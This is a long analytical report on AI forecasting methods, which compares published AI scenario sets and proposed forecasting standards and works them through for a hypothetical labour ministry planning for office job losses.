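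That argument is coherent, but nobody can test it fully until such systems exist, which is why Sarma and colleagues think the diffusion crux will be harder to resolve step by step than the other two. Some barriers to diffusion are work that has to be done, while others depend on people's permission or acceptance. AI can draft an insurer's application to a regulator in minutes, but it can't approve the application or make a customer comfortable with having a claim refused by a machine. Better AI should shorten the delay a lot if most of it comes from retraining staff and connecting old databases. If liability, regulation and public opposition cause most of the delay, better AI may shorten it only a little, and could even lengthen it by frightening people.

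The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side, and much of it is old. Sarma and colleagues report that a study in Denmark found AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Both results are consistent with a technology that affects the economy slowly or with the early years of one that affects it quickly. Firms usually have to invest in new processes before a general-purpose technology raises productivity, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve.

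AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a more recent study of software, the field where adoption has been quickest. The study, which Ars Technica reported in October, found that AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. This supports Kapoor and his colleagues for now. The bottleneck would disappear if firms came to trust AI to do the reviewing, so the labour ministry should ask employers both whether they use AI and whether they still check its work.

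### Regulation, pauses, chips and money

People's choices also affect how AI develops. Governments can regulate it or restrict chip sales, companies can pause development, and investors can stop funding it. A forecaster can treat any of these choices as a driver that may vary, as a fixed assumption, or as a decision the forecast is meant to inform. The best option depends mostly on who will use the forecast.

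The Government Office for Science leaves new British policy out of its scenarios because it uses them to test that policy. It keeps global cooperation as a driver because Britain can influence other countries' choices but doesn't control them. This division makes sense for a government acting as a whole, but a single department controls less. The labour ministry can decide on retraining and income support, but a financial regulator may decide whether insurers can settle claims without human review. The ministry would therefore have to add some British policy to the scenarios as a driver.

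Lifland and colleagues make their forecast for 2027 conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has also published separate proposals, including "How to pace the US frontier". Keeping the forecast separate from the proposals makes sense for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because it needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. But a labour ministry has no say in that decision, so it needs a forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown.

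Converting one into the other is less simple than it looks. Suppose fast and slow progress would be equally likely if nobody intervened, and that governments would intervene in 60 per cent of the fast cases but only 10 per cent of the slow ones. The four possibilities are:

| | Governments intervene | Nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | 20% |
| Slow progress | 5% | 45% |

In this example, the chance of fast progress is 50 per cent and the chance that nobody intervenes is 65 per cent. Multiplying them gives about 33 per cent, but the chance of both is only 20 per cent because governments are most likely to intervene when progress is fast. Forecasters who write "assuming no slowdown" should therefore specify whether they mean that nobody is able to intervene or that nobody chooses to. The chance of fast progress is 50 per cent in the first case and 31 per cent (20/65)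 in the second.

The effect of chip controls depends on the takeoff crux of how easily labour can replace compute in research. Suppose AI has multiplied research labour by 1,000 and a government then halves the compute available for research. With a = 0.5 and r = −1, the speed of progress also halves. With r = 0, it falls by 29 per cent, and with r = 0.61, by less than 1 per cent. Someone who believes in the bottleneck should treat chip controls as a major driver, while someone who believes that labour easily replaces compute can almost ignore their effect on software research. Chip controls could still matter for training new models and for running AI in offices. Tadepalli's calculation gives a similar result, and Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute.

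Financing is a driver for nearly everyone, because no single government or company controls it and it can change well before 2030. It also depends on the other drivers, since revenue from AI pays for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026.

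Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, since OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If, hypothetically, OpenAI started at $10 billion and grew threefold a year while Anthropic started at $1 billion and grew tenfold, their total revenue would grow 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had risen. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it makes up most of the total. Growth can also disappoint. According to a report in October 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. A planner should at least try a version in which investors cut back and compute grows more slowly.

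The labour ministry might sort these choices as follows:

| Choice | Who makes it | Treatment in the ministry's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and income support | The ministry | Decision under test |
| Human review of insurance claims | Regulators and insurers | Driver |
| A pause in frontier development | AI companies and foreign governments | Driver, with a separate forecast for each case |
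| Chip controls | Mainly foreign governments | Driver, if research compute is a bottleneck |
| Financing of AI companies | Investors and customers | Driver |
| Basic structure of employment law | Parliament | Fixed assumption until 2030, unless a reform is likely |

Whether forecasters allow for a pause could change what the ministry does. Its 75 per cent chance of sufficiently capable AI came partly from forecasters who assume no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay such AI beyond 2030, the probability of mass redundancies by this route falls to 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. It would be lower still if governments mostly intervened when progress was fast. Because 12 per cent is below the 15 per cent at which the income-support system pays for itself, the ministry could pay for the system's design now and put off building it until it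 knows whether a pause is coming.

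## How can scenarios from different studies be compared?

The labour ministry has so far tested its plan mostly against the five British scenarios. Other organisations have also published scenarios, and the ministry might worry more about mass redundancies if most of these included them. But it can't reliably tell from the titles whether two scenarios describe the same future.

The Government Office for Science published its current set of scenarios in June 2026, and four other sets are worth comparing with it. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, contains five stories with two endings each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the OECD, describes four trajectories, ranging from a stall in AI progress to an acceleration. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and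 Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, presents eight futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and how AGI affects the balance of power between states. *AI 2027* is a single story with two endings.

### Why the scenarios don't line up

Scenarios from different studies can end in different years, so comparing only their endings does not show how they differ at a given date. The British scenarios describe 2030, but they diverge late. Progress slows after 2028 in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and the much more capable systems of "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" arrive from 2029. At the end of 2027, the ministry might not be able to tell which of these four scenarios it was in. By then, AI has already reached superintelligence in *AI 2027*, while in one ending of "Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, progress has been flat for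 about a year.

The studies also measure capability differently. The British scale compares AI with an average person or an expert on a minority of cognitive tasks, a majority of them, or virtually all of them. Hobbs and colleagues use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of scales for separate abilities such as language and social interaction. Ratings on one are hard to convert to the other. If an AI system writes better than any expert but handles people worse than an average adult, whether it beats people at most tasks depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter summary of the eight futures, defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, a single threshold with no levels below it.

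Even the same phrase can refer to different achievements. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer, and it rarely makes mistakes. On METR's fast trend, AI would reach month-long tasks in about August 2027, but that trend is based on mostly software tasks and a 50% success rate. Someone who compared only task lengths would conclude that the British scenarios were two years behind the trend.

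The words "slow" and "fast" are harder to compare across studies than the dates. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. In "Plateau", models still make basic mistakes about everyday physics in early 2026, and developers then run out of good data. The Centre for Future Generations calls this path "gradual", meaning that progress levels off and gives way to narrower, specialised systems. Forecasters who expect a gradual takeoff, by contrast, expect progress to continue to superhuman AI.

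Economic terms vary just as much. The Government Office for Science describes "Augmented Growth" as an economic boom and suggests that the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. That works out at

(4/3)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 2.9 per cent a year

British ministers would be delighted with economic growth of 2.9 per cent, but a forecaster who defines transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of growth would say that it had not arrived.

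Policy is harder to adjust for. The British scenarios leave out new British policy, whereas "Decentralised Mayhem", the other ending of "Plateau", includes major government action. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models above a certain size, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. Suppose one study assumes no policy response and puts job losses among office workers at 10 per cent, while another includes a response and puts them at 6 per cent. If a response would halve the losses, the first study's figure would fall to 5 per cent, so the second study is more pessimistic despite its lower figure.

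Readers also bring their own assumptions, so comparing scenarios won't settle what to do about them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a war game at RAND. Participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then asked for government support after crossing a threshold that it claimed was AGI. All participants were given this scenario, but those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

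### Building a comparison table

It helps to choose the columns of a comparison table before reading the studies. Columns taken from the British report make every other study look incomplete, while RAND's leave out jobs, which a reader could easily fail to notice. The table below covers time and capability. "Not an axis" means that the study doesn't use the feature to distinguish its scenarios, though individual stories may mention it.

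| Study | Horizon | Capability at the end | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | From outperforming people at a minority of cognitive tasks to outperforming experts at virtually all | In one scenario of five, from 2029 |
| Centre for Future Generations | About 2029 | From narrow, specialised systems to fully autonomous general agents | Fast or gradual, one of two main variables |
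| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | From stalled to accelerated progress, on the OECD's scales | At the accelerated end of the range |
| Pavel and colleagues | Long run | AGI is the starting premise | Not an axis |
| *AI 2027* | Main story to late 2027, then two endings | Superintelligence | During 2027 |

The remaining columns show who controls AI, how it spreads, what governments do and how likely the study considers its futures.

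| Study | Concentration of developers | Diffusion | Policy | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | From two American companies to many companies and countries | Separate axes for adoption and job losses | New British policy left out, foreign policy included | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | One dominant actor or several, the other main variable | Part of each story, not an axis | Governments act within the stories | None, chosen as plausible and diverse |
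| Hobbs and colleagues | Not an axis | Not an axis | A baseline for policymakers to use | None, all four presented as plausible |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralised or decentralised, a main axis | Not an axis | Not an axis, though the balance of power is | None, presented as illustrations |
| *AI 2027* | One American company leads, with China behind | Part of the story | The choice to race or slow down separates the endings | None for the whole path |

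(Even copying the scores takes care. The British report gives "Slow Burn" 4 for security in its text, but its description of the chart puts the score at around 5.)

The last column is the easiest to misread. *AI 2027* describes its goal as "predictive accuracy", while the Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are not predictions. But the *AI 2027* team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, so listing 2027 as their central forecast would put it one to eight years too early.

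The entries marked "not an axis" matter most to the labour ministry. Only the British set treats job losses as a separate variable, so the ministry can't count how many of the five sets predict mass redundancies. The lack of such a scenario in a study about the balance of power is not evidence of how likely redundancies are.

### Which futures recur

With the differences in view, the ministry can look for futures that appear more than once.

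| Future | Closest scenarios |
|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | "Plateau" with its first ending, and the OECD's stalled trajectory |
| Progress slows, but from a high level | "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" |
| Open models lead to large-scale misuse | "Open Frontier" and "Decentralised Mayhem" |
| A few companies control very capable AI | "Transformation Economy" and "Big AI" |
| The United States and China race for advanced AI | "Take-Off", the Centre for Future Generations' arms race and *AI 2027* |
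| AI can do most remote work, but unemployment stays stable | "Augmented Growth" |

The OECD's stalled trajectory and "Plateau" cover the low end missing from the British range, so a planner worried about stagnation can use an existing scenario instead of writing one.

Other scenarios match on one variable but differ on another. A few firms dominate the market in both "Big AI", from the Centre for Future Generations, and "Transformation Economy", where two American companies hold nearly all of it. But AI agents in "Big AI" aren't fully reliable, so people remain essential partners, as in "Augmented Growth". In "Transformation Economy", AI has replaced people in most cognitive tasks, and only half of those replaced find new work. A competition regulator could therefore treat "Big AI" and "Transformation Economy" as the same future, but a labour ministry would need to consider them separately.

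"Slow Burn" and "A Bright Winter", the first ending of "Plateau", also differ in a way that matters for jobs, which a comparison of capability alone would miss. In both, AI falls short of investors' hopes. In "A Bright Winter", most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 they see AI as just another tool. In "Slow Burn", public opposition is considerable, firms restrict what AI may do, and the most junior staff lose their jobs.

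Comparing the full stories also shows that all three of these slower futures include a financial shock, which their titles don't mention. AI shares collapse in 2027 in "A Bright Winter", and a market correction comes in 2028 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn" the correction also reduces credit and business investment, and many start-ups fail. These stories suggest that the ministry should test its plan against a drop in hiring unrelated to automation, because employment could suffer even if AI progress is slow.

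The British scenarios were missing a future in which AI could do most office work but few firms use it that way. None of the five sets is built around that future.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies are not independent. The British and Centre for Future Generations teams shared advisers, including Hamish Hobbs, who is also the lead author of the OECD paper. Suppose three teams each have a 20 per cent chance of overlooking an important future. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If they all rely on the same advisers and evidence, that chance could be close to 20 per cent.

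### How climate researchers compare their models

Climate researchers had a similar problem and dealt with much of it by agreeing on common inputs. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five storylines about how the world could develop this century without new climate policy. They describe a move towards sustainability, a continuation of historical trends, rivalry between regions, deepening inequality, and rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Each includes population and GDP projections for individual countries.

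Modelling teams feed these projections into their own models of energy and land use to calculate emissions. They can then add climate policies and see what difference the policies make. Keeping the storyline separate from the policy prevents researchers from unknowingly comparing a future in which governments act with one in which they don't. SSP5-8.5, the high-emissions scenario that succeeded RCP8.5, is named for the fifth storyline and for how strongly greenhouse gases and other human influences heat the planet in 2100, in this case by 8.5 watts per square metre.

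CFG lists the pathways as one of the models for its own scenarios because they combine stories with carefully modelled economic baselines. To see the benefit of common inputs, suppose two teams estimate the share of office jobs lost to AI by 2030, and both use the same two storylines. The figures are invented.

| | Firms adopt AI slowly | Firms adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's model | 3% | 9% |
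| Team B's model | 5% | 15% |

Differences within a column come from the models, because the inputs are the same, while differences within a row come from the storyline. If each team had chosen its own storyline, Team A might have published only its 9 per cent figure and Team B only its 5 per cent figure. Readers would have concluded that Team A was more pessimistic, although Team B's model gives higher losses in both storylines.

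Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, and that structured disagreement is more useful than consensus. Common inputs would help to identify disagreements about facts and models, and would make it easier to give AI models the scrutiny that Sarma and colleagues want, comparable to that in climate modelling.

### What the pathways leave out

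In 2024, Henrik Carlsen and colleagues argued that the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways neglect AI. If they are right, every study that uses these five scenarios has the same omission. AI could change economic growth, electricity demand and income inequality, all of which affect emissions.

A moderate effect of AI might not matter much, because the pathways already cover a wide range of economic growth, and energy demand can be modelled without specifying whether higher productivity came from AI or from better schools. A future like "Take-Off" is harder to fit into the pathways. In it, growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom while unemployment rises above recession levels and owners of assets take most of the gains. The pathway with the fastest growth describes a fairly equal world, and the one about inequality has slower growth. Widening the existing GDP range would not produce the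 combination in "Take-Off", so the pathways would need a new storyline or a variant of an old one.

Climate researchers could address the problem in the review of the pathways that began in 2026. They could start by running one or two AI variants of the existing pathways to see whether emissions change enough to matter.

### Could AI have a common set of its own?

Small versions of shared scenarios already exist for AI. The Government Office for Science wants British departments to use its scenarios as a shared baseline and add details for their own fields, as the health department did. The OECD reports that its four trajectories contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments around the world. But unlike the climate pathways, neither set gives modellers a common table of numbers.

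The numbers would go out of date much faster than those for the climate. World population grows by about 1 per cent a year, so a projection that is slightly old is still useful. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a starting value that is one year old is too low by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Sarma and colleagues note that the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year because AI capabilities advanced too fast for its annual schedule. They add that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading companies released major new models, each of which briefly took top positions on capability benchmarks before the next one overtook it.

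"Plateau" also shows how quickly events can overtake a storyline. In it, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported rapid growth on tasks with checkable answers. A stall could still happen, but it would now start from a much higher level. If a common set included "Plateau" as written, modellers would be studying a future that had already failed to happen.

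Some parts of a scenario go out of date faster than others. The Government Office for Science completely rewrote the evidence behind its scenarios in 2026 but hardly had to change its critical uncertainties. Who controls AI, how widely firms use it and whether states cooperate were still open questions after nearly three years of rapid progress. A common set of scenarios could therefore keep its storylines for several years and update its numbers every few months, with a date on each version.

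Releasing new versions of the inputs often would bring back some of the original problem. If one team used the March numbers and another used the September numbers, readers again couldn't tell how much of the difference in results came from the inputs and how much from the models. Teams could solve this by running their models on both versions, which is easy with a computer model but hard with a set of stories that took months of workshops to write. For stories, recording the starting conditions might be enough, so that readers can see which ones no longer hold.

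Modellers would also have to agree on which numbers to use in common. Population and GDP come largely from public statistics. The closest equivalents for AI might include the compute available for research, the price of running a capable system and the fraction of AI research done by AI, but AI companies hold much of the best data on these. Sarma and colleagues think individual companies may be reluctant to disclose measures of research automation because of competition and concerns about regulation. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would be difficult if the main shared inputs came from those organisations.

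### The danger of sharing the same mistakes

A common set of scenarios makes models comparable, but an error in the set can carry over to every model that uses it. The climate pathways neglect AI, for example, and many studies misused RCP8.5 because they shared the same misunderstanding of it. AI forecasting already has a milder form of this problem. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both rely on Cotra's range for the compute requirement, so if that range is too high or too low, agreement between the two models is weak evidence that they are right.

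A common set of storylines would be most dangerous if funders and governments came to expect every study to use it. A team with an unusual idea would then have to present it as a departure from the standard, and some teams wouldn't bother. One safeguard would be to ask every team to run the common storylines plus at least one of its own that breaks a shared assumption. If several teams independently broke the same assumption and got very different results, the next version of the set should include the alternative.

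If several studies share a wrong number, such as a doubling time that is too long, the next measurements will usually reveal the mistake. Studies that share storylines can also all miss the same one, which is harder to notice because no measurement contradicts the omission.

The labour ministry could start without an international agreement. It could use the British scenarios as its common set, add the OECD's stalled trajectory, and write one more in which AI is highly capable but insurers and regulators keep people in charge of most decisions. It could then ask two outside teams to estimate office job losses in all seven scenarios, using the same figures for the workforce and the price of AI. If the teams disagreed most about the ministry's own scenario, the ministry should use its next survey to ask employers what keeps them from letting AI work unsupervised.

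## What standards have been proposed, and are they followed?

AI forecasting has no agreed standard for judging how well the work was done. If the labour ministry hires two outside teams to estimate office job losses, it will have to assess them without one. Sarma and colleagues make detailed proposals for a standard in their review for RAND.

### What RAND proposes

| Proposal | Failure it should prevent |
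|---|---|
| Independent replication | A coding error or fragile assumption goes unnoticed |
| Competing models with different structures | Forecasts agree only because they share a blind spot |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to break a forecast | The forecast's creators overlook the ways it could fail |
| A common record of parameter choices | Nobody can tell why two models give different dates |
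| Standard question wording and resolution criteria | A change of wording looks like a change of opinion |
| Scored forecasts of milestones 6 to 24 months ahead | Forecasters never find out how accurate they are |
| Independence from AI companies | A company influences the tests and forecasts that others use to judge it |

Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models. Outsiders have criticised the assumptions behind Cotra's biological anchors, but Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce such models or look for coding errors. Published models can contain errors, such as the miscalculated speed-up in one of the AI 2027 models, which its creators reported about eight months after publication.

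A common record of parameters would help readers tell whether forecasts differ because of their models or their inputs. Davidson's takeoff model originally predicted AGI in 2040, and GATE, with its median settings, predicts 2034. But AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, so the difference between 2040 and 2034 reflects when each team chose its inputs more than how the models work.

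Nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI exists, which is the case for scoring near-term forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. They suggest giving more weight to people who do well on questions that resolve within two years, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to apply those weights to questions about the distant future.

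Two recent disputes explain the call for independence. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Forecasters still need the companies' data, so Sarma and colleagues want the companies to record, in a standard format, how much of their research AI does. The companies could later share these records with regulators or trusted evaluators.

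The RAND review itself falls short of some of these standards. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its prose, while the researchers set the direction, checked the facts and revised the text. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and papers that did not exist, and each co-author then went through every reference. They also say that it is not a systematic review. They found the main works from their own knowledge of the field, so they may have missed some.

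This does little to weaken the proposals, which readers can judge on their merits. It matters more for claims about what the field lacks, because the review would omit any replication that the researchers didn't know about and the language models didn't mention.

### What makes a good scenario

Scenario writers hold that a scenario should be consistent, plausible and relevant to a decision, and that the scenarios in a set should differ enough for a plan to succeed in one and fail in another. Barnett and colleagues find that scholars emphasise consistency and plausibility. CFG also selected for relevance, and both CFG and the British team looked for variety.

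These criteria can conflict. Moving scenarios towards the extremes makes them more different from each other but less plausible. No agreed framework exists for settling such conflicts. CFG cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology policy lacks standard frameworks, and CFG does not offer its own method as one that others can simply repeat.

Barnett and colleagues also quote the view that scenarios are always "selective and political", however objective their authors try to be. No checklist can remove that problem, but a team can be open about who chose the scenarios. Barnett and colleagues describe four levels of participation, in which outsiders may be consulted, be included, collaborate or own the work. At the labour ministry, asking trade unions to comment on a finished draft would be consultation. Letting the unions write one of the scenarios would give them much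 more influence over what the ministry prepares for.

Their own paper shows what a systematic review involves. They published their search terms, and two of them screened abstracts until they almost always agreed on which papers to include (their Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They reduced 555 records to 59 papers. However, they searched only one computing association's library, and the same search would have missed nearly all influential AI forecasts, most of which appear on blogs and organisations' websites.

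### Four works against a checklist

The table applies six checks to the British scenarios of 2026, CFG's scenarios, the AI Futures Model and the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. A dash means there is not enough evidence to give a mark, which is different from a fail.

| Check | British scenarios | CFG's scenarios | AI Futures Model | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
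| Defined variables | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reasons for ranges | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Open code or data | No | Partly | Partly | – |
| Sensitivity tests | None reported | Partly | Yes | – |
| Log of changes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| Outside review | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |

**Defined variables.** The Government Office for Science describes the two ends of each axis but not the scores in between. It gives adoption a 4 both in "Augmented Growth", where around half of businesses have adopted AI, and in "Take-Off", where most businesses use it. The equal scores may be defensible because the axis also covers how much autonomy people give AI, but an outside team couldn't work them out from the definitions.

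CFG gives a written condition for each of its nine parameters. AI Futures Project defines even superintelligence numerically, as a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. That definition is precise enough for a simulation, although nobody knows how to measure it. The panel's question about the Millennium Prize Problems covers a clear set of problems, but solutions found with substantial help from AI also count, and people could disagree about how much help is substantial.

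**Reasons for ranges.** The Government Office for Science's report includes a long annex of evidence and compares the speed of adoption in three scenarios with that of electrification, the internet and smartphones. But the annex states that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, while the figures in the introduction imply a doubling about every three months. It is hard to tell which rate the capability axis is based on.

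CFG explains why each parameter matters but usually not why its threshold has a particular value, such as why a safety agreement needs 20 members rather than 10. It gives better reasons for its compute projections, in which growth slows because of limits on electricity, chip manufacturing, data and communication between chips. The AI Futures Model gets a partial mark because its creators call many of its values intuitive guesses. The panel also gets a partial mark, because the spread of its members' answers does not justify the ends of a range.

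**Open code or data.** For a set of scenarios, the equivalent of code is the list of judgements the team used to select them. The British team did not publish the pairs it ruled out, while CFG published its exclusion rules but not the reasoning behind every merger. AI Futures Project has a website where anyone can change the model's inputs and read a full explanation of how it works. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents an older model, goes further by inviting users to report problems in a public code repository.

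**Sensitivity tests.** The British team submitted its drafts to workshops and peer review, but its methodology chapter reports no test of whether different judgements would have produced different scenarios. CFG considered the effect of changing single parameters when it merged scenarios but doesn't give full results. The AI Futures Model's creators have published results from their own tests, including the five-year delay from switching to exponential growth.

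Outsiders have tested the AI Futures Model too. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts. It finds that the value of this skill, measured in extra compute, doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model imply a doubling every 8 points or so. Changing that input alone raised the share of simulations with a "taste-only singularity" from 51 to 88 per cent. In these simulations, better research taste is enough to make each doubling of AI capability faster than the last.

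The researchers call their results naive extrapolations because they depend on the rate among recent models continuing. Even so, the test shows that this input deserves more attention than most.

**Log of changes.** The Government Office for Science lists the main changes to each scenario and usually gives a reason. However, the list wrongly gives the new score for access in "Slow Burn" as 2, while the scenario itself has a 3. The document also gives three different dates for the earlier report: January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025. CFG describes only some of its changes, such as a new ending added after Chinese developers released strong open-weight models.

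AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and it documents changes to its model. Even small changes are worth logging. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its database of AI models records that in June 2024 Epoch AI redefined the database's confidence ratings in terms of 90 per cent confidence intervals. Someone who combined older and newer copies of the data without knowing this could easily misread the ratings.

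**Outside review.** The British report lists 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or advised on it. It does not separate the two groups, although someone who helped shape a draft is a less independent judge of it. CFG refers to 20 experts but lists 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The others include Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose *AI 2027* project supplied some of the compute projections that CFG used as upper limits. They could tell whether CFG had understood their figures but were unlikely to be the harshest critics of them. The AI Futures Model gets a partial mark because outsiders have tested it since publication. A commissioned review by people with no stake in the model would earn it a full mark.

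Some checks need to be adapted for a panel. A sensitivity test would ask the same question in two ways, as Grace and colleagues did. Open data would mean publishing anonymous answers, and a log would record every change of wording.

Counting the marks is a poor way to rank the four works, because openness makes mistakes easier to find. CFG published both its definitions and its exclusion rules, so readers can see that two of the rules contradict the definitions. The British team may have made similar mistakes in its unpublished judgements. A work can also pass every check and still be wrong if its team and reviewers share a false belief.

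### Common formats and shared mistakes

Some people will object that standards, like common scenario sets, can make forecasters think alike and repeat each other's mistakes. If every survey uses the same question, nobody learns about outcomes the question leaves out.

Reliance on a few models already carries the same risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI laboratories, assumes that takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories go at full speed. Under that assumption, coordination between them cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. With a takeoff of 36 months, coordination cuts it to 4 per cent, so the conclusion hardly changes. The study compares these durations with the AI Futures Model's published forecasts, whose medians run from 9 to 18 months. But the 90th percentiles of those forecasts start at 3.6 years (43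 months), which is longer than either duration tested. And if the AI Futures Model is wrong about takeoff, agreement with it doesn't show that the study's durations are realistic.

The best reply is to standardise how forecasters report their assumptions but let them choose the assumptions. If forecasters had to fill in a form with their doubling time and the reason for it, they could still use any doubling time, and unusual choices would be easier to spot. Sarma and colleagues want more variety as well as more checking, and suggest bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

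A lack of standards can narrow people's thinking too. Barnett and colleagues note that researchers use so many names for scenario methods that someone who works on "speculative design" may never come across scenario planning. Common terms would help researchers find each other's work.

### When review is too slow

CFG held its structured feedback sessions in November 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model, and CFG revised its scenarios to account for such developments. CFG says these revisions did not go through structured outside review, so the version the experts had examined most closely was already out of date.

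Keeping good records also takes time. AI Futures Project published its Q2 2026 update late, partly because it had to implement and document model changes. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their research agenda would not matter under the shortest timelines, because AI would overtake the institutions before they were built. They still think the work is worth starting, because it would be far better to build infrastructure that proves unnecessary than to lack it when it is needed.

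One proposal for handling fast-moving evidence is closer to quantitative finance than to a yearly report, with several models drawing on many frequent signals and analysts adjusting the results. Careful review would still be needed, but it can move more slowly than the updates. The labour ministry could ask each team to enter new data within two weeks of a major METR release, using equations that outsiders had already checked. Any change to the equations would need a new review. Until then, the team could publish the old and new results together, with the new ones marked as provisional.

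### Forecasts that change the future

A published forecast can help bring about or prevent what it predicts, which social scientists call reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for its plans, and companies that fell behind it expected to lose out.

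AI forecasts could also affect the outcomes they predict. A prediction of AGI by 2030 may attract investors, whose money buys compute that makes AGI by that date more likely. A frightening forecast may lead to regulation that delays AGI. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks, so an optimistic story can spread among people who treat each other's agreement as evidence.

Forecasts are harder to score when they influence the outcome, a problem known as reflexivity. Suppose a team tells the labour ministry that 20 per cent of insurance clerks will lose their jobs to AI by 2030. In response, the ministry expands retraining, insurers move many clerks to other work, and only 12 per cent lose their jobs. The forecast looks far too high, even if 20 per cent would have lost their jobs without these measures.

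The team could instead give two figures in advance, perhaps 20 per cent without the scheme and 13 per cent with it. The ministry could then directly score only the second, so the team's estimate of how many jobs the scheme saved would remain uncertain. Piloting the scheme in some regions but not others would help to check that estimate.

Keeping forecasts secret would avoid some of these effects, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Officials and investors would still act on the forecasts they heard in private. Sarma and colleagues add that a shared forecast can be useful because people respond to it, for instance by starting safety research earlier.

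### Tripwires and reassessment triggers

A tripwire is a threshold that commits an organisation in advance to a particular response. Tripwires appeal because they stop people from endlessly postponing a hard decision. AI systems have passed professional examinations, saturated difficult benchmarks and gained hundreds of millions of users, but none of these milestones caused a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their meaning once AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

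AI companies have used thresholds more, through safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. The Government Office for Science cites one case from 2025, when Anthropic activated such safeguards. But CFG considers it very uncertain whether a company would stop development when its own policy called for a pause, because the company might find a way to carry on.

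Sarma and colleagues recommend setting reassessment triggers, which are developments that require planners to review their assumptions but don't commit them to a particular response. Their examples are AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

METR's results give a rough idea of when the software trigger might come. If a project of several weeks means at least 80 hours of skilled work, the 27-hour time horizon of November 2026 has to grow by

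log₂(80/27) ≈ 1.6 doublings

At 3.6 months each, that takes a little under six months, until about May 2027. The ministry would have to decide beforehand whether METR's measure counts. Otherwise, its staff could disagree in the summer of 2027 about whether AI had crossed the threshold.

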